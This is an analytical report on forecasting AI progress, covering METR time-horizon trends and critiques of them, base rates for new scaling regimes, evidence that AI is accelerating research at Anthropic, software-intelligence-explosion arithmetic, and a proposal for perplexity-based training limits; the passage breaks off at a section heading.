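The forecasts that missed in 2026 were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster, and put a 20% chance on anything above 40 hours. By early March, less than two months after her forecast, the estimate for the newly released Opus 4.6 was about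 12 hours. A 40-hour horizon, or a working week, by November would be at the edge of the range she thought likely.

Cotra's account also shows how slowly a change of slope becomes visible. Most later analyses date the faster trend to 2024, and Epoch AI ties it to the arrival of reasoning models, but in January 2026 a careful forecaster still couldn't tell whether it was real. Forecasters can just as easily expect a change that doesn't come. *METR Time Horizons* included a scenario in which growth returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but Faisal's figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that so far.

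### How solid is the time-horizon trend?

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings are all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

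An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, those people would have finished sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

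Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

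This could make some past growth look more impressive than it was, especially in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through that range. It doesn't explain the speed of growth since early 2025. By then the best models had horizons beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, and the horizon kept doubling about every four months.

METR's chart can show a trend over several years, but one new model's result isn't enough to show whether the trend has changed. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress on the original trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the later model was obviously more capable.

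### Lewis's objection about units

All these forecasts use words such as "jump" and "acceleration", which assume that units of progress are equal. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units. He compares benchmarks with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say that ten points on a benchmark are always the same amount of progress. A higher score usually means a better model, but it does not show how much better.

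Time horizons are Lewis's clearest example of how the choice of scale changes the apparent size of an advance. In the figures he uses, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. Measured in minutes, the increase of 426 is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it is 1.3, a good year's progress, compared with more than 8 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Lewis also finds that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's tasks, so the increase in raw score was a modest 8 points or so.

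He suspects that the exponential growth reflects human work more than AI. The time people need rises very quickly as a task gets harder for them, and it varies greatly from person to person. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty and a model's ability rises steadily, the model's time horizon will rise exponentially.

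The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human timings, but its units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. On a benchmark of standard steepness, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that this alone changes little, because ranking the models gives nearly the same result, with a correlation of 0.97.

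Lewis is more worried about which tests go into the measures. METR's set combines very short programming tasks, about a quarter of the total, with much longer ones. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability, so steady progress would look faster once models could do the short ones. The trend does steepen at about that point. Epoch AI's index also gained many new reasoning benchmarks from 2024, and these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If he is right, both measures show an acceleration in 2024 partly because they share a flaw in their mix of tests.

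METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, so passing more tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%. The perfect score on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his evidence on 2024 far from conclusive. WeirdML V2, which is the same benchmark for the whole period, shows no acceleration, as his account predicts, but Epoch AI can explain that by the kinds of tasks developers used for reinforcement learning. His objection is strongest against claims about the size of an advance or whether progress is "really" exponential. It matters much less for a forecast that a model will complete half of a fixed set of eight-hour tasks by a certain date, because anyone can check that without deciding what a unit of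 ability is worth.

### When models outgrow the tests

Checking such a forecast requires tasks long enough to challenge new models, and METR was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. That January, METR had re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But when a model passes nearly every task, METR cannot tell how long its time horizon is, only that it is long. Harder tasks are slow to write, and timing people on work that takes weeks is expensive, so METR had to estimate how long many of its longest tasks would take people.

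In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models that could complete a week of checkable programming still failed at tasks that depended on judgement, so a longer time horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well models will do on tasks that require judgement.

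A single index can hide smaller differences of the same sort. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models work from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the index.

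Extrapolated time horizons may be far longer than those seen in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when he uses estimates for each company's own models instead.

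Some of that gap comes from comparing a benchmark with ordinary work, which includes vague requests and tasks that nobody could complete as asked. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success. Impossible tasks would distort the level of the horizon more than its growth. The more serious problem for forecasters is therefore Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate at which AI is taking over real research work.

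## Can the arrival of a new regime be forecast?

Forecasters who extend a trend in capability scores assume that new methods will keep arriving about as often, and helping about as much, as they did while the trend was forming. They can test that assumption by counting past inventions in AI and by looking at how other technologies advanced. Simple counts give a chance of between one-fifth and three-fifths that a new scaling regime will arrive within two years. The range is wide mainly because people disagree about what counts as one. Early signs are more useful for identifying promising methods than for predicting when they will lead to a new regime.

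### Counting past inventions

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is addressed to people who think human-level AI is far off because it will need a "new paradigm". Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more:

P(new advance within x years) = x/(t + x)

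The transformer is nine years old, so t = 9. The chance of an equally important advance is 3/12 = 25% within three years and 9/18 = 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t = 16, so the chance is 25% within about 5 years and 50% within 16. He expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will increasingly help them.

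A forecaster who counts several advances can estimate a rate instead. If n new regimes arrived in the past T years and the rate is constant, then

P(new regime within x years) = 1 − e^(−nx/T)

Three regimes in nine years give a 49% chance of another within two years, and two regimes give 36%.

This model treats the estimated rate as exact. Suppose instead that the forecaster is unsure of the rate, and beforehand considers it as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 a year as between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on for every doubling. The chance then becomes 1 − (T/(T + x))^n. With n = 1, this is Alexander's formula, so the two approaches differ less than they seem.

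| Regimes counted since 2017 | n | Chance within two years, constant rate | Chance within two years, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| Transformer; reasoning models | 2 | 36% | 33% |
| Transformer; RL on checkable answers; longer thinking | 3 | 49% | 45% |
| Those three and mixture-of-experts | 4 | 59% | 55% |

Switching between the formulas changes the answer by at most four points, while adding one regime to the list raises it by 10 to 16 points. Any row could reasonably be defended, because it is unclear what should count as a regime. OpenAI's o1 let developers scale both RL and thinking time, which could count as one regime or two. Mixture-of-experts probably makes the pretraining curve steeper, but nobody has measured its exponent well. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the 2022 training of chatbots on human feedback, which was mostly a one-off gain.

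All four rows also count the transformer, whose invention marks the start of the nine years. Counting the event that starts the period inflates the estimated rate. Without the transformer, the third row has two regimes, and the chance of a new one within two years falls to 36%. Even if everyone agreed on three regimes, three is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about one regime every 15 years to one a year, which puts the two-year chance between 13% and 86%.

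Alexander's formula is just as sensitive to which past advance it counts from. It gives about a 47% chance of another advance the size of o1 within two years, counting from o1's announcement a little over two years ago. The chance of one as important as the transformer in the same period is 18%, counting from the transformer.

### Do new methods arrive when old ones stall?

Alexander also argues that forecasters may not need to predict the next method. While language models keep improving with scale, leading laboratories have little reason to commit to other methods. If the gains stopped, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried ideas that researchers had already proposed, until one worked and progress resumed at the same rate. He expects little delay between invention and full use. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but laboratories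 spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the compute.

Events since 2024 partly support him. OpenAI's capability scores kept rising through 2025 while its pretraining loss barely moved, because RL and longer thinking became the main sources of improvement. The company also went from o1 to o3, which used ten times as much training compute, in only four months, so developers can scale a new method quickly once they have it.

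The order of events fits less well, because in both cases the method with the better scaling curve appeared while the old one was still producing gains. OpenAI announced o1 before the press reports of late 2024 that larger pretraining runs were disappointing, and the research behind it must have started even earlier. LSTMs had not stalled when the transformer appeared, either. Researchers had published very little on how LSTMs scaled, so nobody knew how far they could go.

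The rate of improvement also changed, and in Epoch AI's tests the trend line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the one for other models. Someone who followed Alexander's advice in early 2024 and extended the existing trend would have underestimated the progress that followed. His list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. Computers were far too slow for much of that time, which is no longer the problem, but the gap shows that decades can pass between large advances in a field.

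### What the critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever expects the next large gains to come more from research than from scaling. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Companies liked scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew that more compute and data would produce a better model. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and thought the field was returning to trying out many ideas, this time with very large computers. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that current methods would keep improving, but that "something important" would still be missing.

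Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other does very well after 100 hours. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that laboratories take inspiration for their RL tasks from the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would help explain why models score well but disappoint in use.

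Jared Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used under 10^26 operations supports Sutskever's view that research is important. Sutskever's doubts about scale are harder to judge. Three months after the interview, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of the fall came from extra compute. Sutskever also described a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. That example is now dated, since the best models finish programming tasks that take a person about a working week. His complaint that models generalise poorly is better supported, since none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of an employee.

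Sutskever discussed one improvement in the most detail: a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. Similarly, a model with a good value function could learn from an unpromising approach after a thousand steps, without waiting for a final score. But Sutskever thinks RL can reach the same results more slowly without a value function. A value function would therefore save compute, but it would be a new scaling regime only if the saving grew with scale.

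In Alexander's summary, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first human-level AI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Summarized this way, neither view includes a date or a score, so no language model short of human-level AI can refute either one.

LeCun popularized the argument that small error rates per token must ruin long outputs. That argument is easier to test, and AI systems have contradicted it by completing week-long programming tasks. Whether Marcus is right depends on what counts as "something else". OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof with a version for Lean, a program that applies explicit logical rules and does not learn. Marcus could call that a hybrid system, while a defender of language models could call Lean a tool that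 the model learned to use, as a mathematician would.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When their project had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR's staff likewise judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. These results show a gap, but showing that it is growing would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task, and most open-ended tests are too new to provide them.

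If the gap persists, the most important next regime would be one that did for open-ended work what RL did for mathematics and code. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described the alternative, in which models might master everything that people turn into a benchmark or a training task, yet never close some remaining gap to real work. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent.

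Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked in the same discussion how far a transformer trained with RL falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. A larger shortfall would leave room for more new regimes, but nobody knows how to measure it.

### Jumps in other technologies

The history of other technologies offers a larger sample. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later. At the previous rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump put the technology 95 years ahead of its trend.

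Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear to establish what progress people should have expected. Only ten events produced a clear jump of over a century, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a rough upper limit for technology in general.

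The study found no ten-year jump in either of its AI examples. One was AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition, although the study had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The other was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

This doesn't make new scaling regimes unlikely, because a ten-year jump is very large in AI. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year on AECI between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be about 160 points, more than seven times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Reasoning models therefore wouldn't count as a jump in this study, however much they changed the field.

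Changes in the rate of progress are a closer match. AI Impacts recorded several that followed a new invention.

| Invention | Measure | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Jet-propelled cars | Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956) | Flight airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
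| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor (1987) | Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the same project, Grace (2020) remarks that a jump is often the start of faster growth. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models also shows a jump followed by faster growth.

Faster growth can also stop abruptly. Egyptian pyramids rose from 62.5 metres, the height of the Pyramid of Djoser, to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Royal Navy ships grew along an accelerating curve that implied arbitrarily large ships by the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger one.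 Some accelerating curves predicted recent AI scores almost as well as Epoch AI's two lines. As with the ships, such a curve can fit past data well and still give little indication of where growth will end.

### The debate over smooth progress

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would advance smoothly or in leaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the conversations. They began with an essay by Christiano, who expected weaker AI systems to have large effects well before a superintelligent one existed. In the transcript, Yudkowsky disputes the essay point by point. He thought an important discovery could move AI far ahead of its trend with little warning.

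Much of the argument was about how to interpret past cases. In the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, was a smaller jump than Yudkowsky believed. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess-program strength over time and say whether the switch to neural networks for judging positions would stand out. AI Impacts' chess data support Christiano, but only as evidence against jumps equal to ten or more years of progress.

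In his later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought that the result, if it held up, contradicted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a serious effort. A few weeks earlier, he had conceded that a small piece of evidence favored Christiano's view.

Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded forecasts on one question that has since been resolved, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI's model reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it the higher probability, so the result is mild evidence for him. It doesn't show that progress was discontinuous, since smooth progress that was faster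 than Christiano expected would have had the same result.

Their disagreement depends partly on what one measures. On AIME, o1 scored about eight times as high as GPT-4o, which looks like one of Yudkowsky's leaps. On broad capability indices, the same period looks like a change in the trend's slope. A new regime can greatly improve performance on the tasks it suits while shifting a broad average much less. Christiano's view is therefore a better guide for forecasting an index, while Yudkowsky's warning matters more for forecasting a particular ability.

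### What early signs look like

Some large jumps were foreseeable. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, tested in 1957, cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have predicted that delivery times would drop sharply once rockets had the range.

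The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, followed a similar pattern. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about the average speed of a record-setting ocean liner. Planes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

In AI, the equivalent sign is a method with a higher exponent that still loses at small budgets. Suppose the new method needs k times as much compute as the old one at a test budget C₀, and its exponent is r times as high. If both have the same loss floor, it catches up at

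C = C₀ · k^(1/(r−1))

A method that needs twice the compute in the test (k = 2) would catch up as follows.

| Ratio of exponents, r | Compute needed to catch up, relative to the test |
|---|---|
| 1.33 (about the transformer's advantage over the LSTM) | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 32 times |
| 1.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1.04 | about 34 million times |

An advantage like the transformer's would show up quickly, while a small improvement in the exponent might never make up for a poor start. Forecasting the catch-up point also requires very accurate measurements. If the true ratio is 1.2 but a team measures one exponent 5% too high and the other 5% too low, its estimate could be 8 or about 3,300 times the test budget, depending on which exponent it overestimates.

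Even if a new method catches up with the existing one only at a thousand times the compute of its first test, the wait may still be short. A laboratory that tests an idea at 10^20 operations can run a test at 10^23 as soon as it chooses to, because its largest models use hundreds of times more than 10^23. The date depends on whether anyone thinks a method that lost the first test is worth testing at the larger scale, and outsiders can't easily observe that choice.

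A method may also depend on something else improving first. Training combined with search worked in board games years before o1, but RL on difficult reasoning problems needed a pretrained model that could already solve some of them. A forecaster could have tracked how often pretrained models solved such problems and asked when the rate would be high enough for RL to work, much as someone in 1910 could have tracked the range of planes. For the same reason, ideas that failed on weak models are worth testing again on stronger ones.

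A modest improvement can also be an important sign of a new regime if it comes from an unexpected source, as happened with superconductors. For decades, physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. This was not far above the existing record, but nobody had expected such a material to superconduct at all. The next year, a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin.

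All these signs also produce false alarms. For instance, the benefit of filtering training text seems to shrink as compute grows, so a small-scale test would overstate it. Estimating how often promising methods fail would require a record of failures, which laboratories rarely publish. Laboratories also hide successes, and the public saw the finished result of o1 before it could see the signs.

### Does AI-run research speed up discovery?

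All the base rates above assume that people do the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far that has changed at one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

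The main public evidence is AECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

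That attribution is the hardest part to check, because a new scaling regime also makes scores rise faster. Anthropic may have been scaling up RL in late 2025, so the faster trend alone can't show that AI did the research. METR saw further evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used the figure in several economic models and concluded that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

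An overall doubling would imply a much larger speedup for researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

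rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

so discovering methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra arrives at a speedup of roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

If the rate at which new regimes arrive also doubled, the chance of one within two years would rise from 36% to 59% if we count two regimes since 2017, and from 49% to 74% if we count three. But AI may speed up small improvements more than large ones. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Finding a steeper curve also requires training runs at several compute budgets, so a shortage of compute could hold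 back discovery even if labour became almost free.

Forecasters have underestimated this kind of acceleration before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

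Agents will probably also find some kinds of regime more easily than others. An agent looking for a steeper pretraining curve can train small models, measure their loss and keep the changes that raise the exponent. Agents are already good at tasks like this, where the results can be checked. Finding a new resource to scale is more open-ended. The gains from o1's reasoning did not appear in its pretraining loss, so an agent told to lower that loss would have had no reason to try it.

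## What would happen to progress if compute or pretraining were capped?

If AI systems take over most AI research, they could keep finding new methods even after training budgets stop growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still look for better algorithms, and each one it found would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The main question about a limit on compute is whether progress would then speed up or fade. A limit on pretraining loss would instead rule out both larger pretraining runs and better pretraining methods once a model reached the limit, but it would still allow reinforcement learning (RL) and longer thinking.

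### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the feedback loop that could cause it. Better algorithms make AI researchers more productive, and those researchers then find further improvements. Working against the loop is the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The balance between the two is usually expressed as a single number:

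r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If research input grows by 20% a year and algorithmic efficiency by 30%, r is 1.5, and each doubling of research input yields roughly one and a half doublings of efficiency. This r is unrelated to the ratio of exponents that is also written r.

When AI does the research on fixed chips, the pace of research doubles each time efficiency does. But cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double again, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The table assumes, only for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

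| r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 2.1 months | 1.7 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 4.0 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 10.1 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 48 months | about 500 years |

The formula has no upper limit on efficiency, so the top rows can't hold indefinitely. It also assumes that labour is the only input to research. If discovery depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, as in Cotra's simple model, doubling labour while the number of chips stays fixed raises research input by only 41%, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. However, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need, which would bring the threshold back towards 1. Eth and Davidson discuss experiment compute and the time needed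 to train each new system as possible bottlenecks.

### Did growing compute inflate r?

Researchers have to estimate r from a period when training compute grew quickly. Writers at Epoch AI, among others, have objected that this makes r look too high. They argue that some inventions became more valuable as developers scaled them up, and that estimates of algorithmic progress count this extra value as a result of research. With a fixed stock of chips, inventions would not gain value this way.

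*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the objection with invented numbers. Suppose mixture-of-experts gave a gain of only 1.1× when researchers discovered it, but 4× after training compute had grown a thousandfold. If research input had quadrupled over the same period and this were the only invention, r would be 1 using the later gain (log 4/log 4) and 0.07 using the earlier one (log 1.1/log 4).

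Forethought estimates a doubling time for efficiency of 7 months for developers who kept scaling up and 13 months at a fixed budget. These estimates imply a milder correction. Multiplying r by 7/13 would lower an estimate of 1.5 to 0.8.

Davidson agrees that the bias exists but thinks it is small in the figures AI companies use. When a company compares this year's algorithms with last year's, both use the transformer, so the transformer's growing advantage over older designs cancels out. Growth in compute can inflate only the value of inventions made since the previous comparison.

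In his example, which is also invented, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It can compare the two years' algorithms in two ways.

| | Usual comparison | Comparison at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency gain | about 3.3× | 2.5× |

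Only the second comparison fits a world in which compute has stopped growing. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, the correction factor is a ratio of logarithms, log 2.5/log 3.3, or about 0.76, which lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 becomes 1.1, which still implies acceleration, but an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.9, which does not. This correction is much smaller than the one in the mixture-of-experts example, but it could determine whether progress accelerates if r is close to 1.

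The invented numbers somewhat favor the objection, because they make the gain grow roughly as C^0.26, where C is training compute. That is close to the roughly C^0.33 for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and far above the C^0.04 measured for model growth. If a typical year's inventions were more like model growth, the correction to r would be only about 5%. Comparing algorithms more often also reduces the bias, because compute grows less between comparisons. Davidson guesses that companies compare them every few months, and if compute triples each year, it grows only 1.3-fold in three months.

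His reply is about how companies measure past progress, but scale-dependence could also make future progress harder. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, raises the problem of automated researchers having little compute for experiments. If a company runs a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each gets at most a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Most of their tests would then be small, and small tests can fail to show that a method has a steeper scaling curve.

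To settle the question about bias, a company would have to publish the scaling curve for its old algorithms and the results of its new algorithms at the old compute budget. In Davidson's example, the extra training run would cost a third as much as training the 2026 model. Calculating r also requires knowing how much research input grew, including compute for experiments.

Outsiders lack most of these figures even for Anthropic, the company METR studied most closely. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its research compute between improving capabilities and improving safety, which bears on the denominator of r. METR also could not publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, which bears on the numerator.

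### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026 partly to argue for using loss, or perplexity, as a shared safety measure. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable.

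He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move on to the next limit. He does not say exactly where the first limit should be.

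OpenAI could reach that window soon. Its best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the period since February 2026, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, reaching those levels would take roughly 10 and 16 months. The slower rate is a better guide if much of the recent fall came from OpenAI catching up after a delay.

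A developer can get around a limit on compute by finding a more efficient algorithm, but this doesn't work for a limit on loss, because that limit applies to the result of pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency.

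Comparing losses across companies would require some adjustment for their different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. For example, a model with a loss of 0.84 would score 0.70 if its tokenizer split the same text into 20% more tokens and it predicted the text equally well overall. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

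### What a limit on loss would leave out

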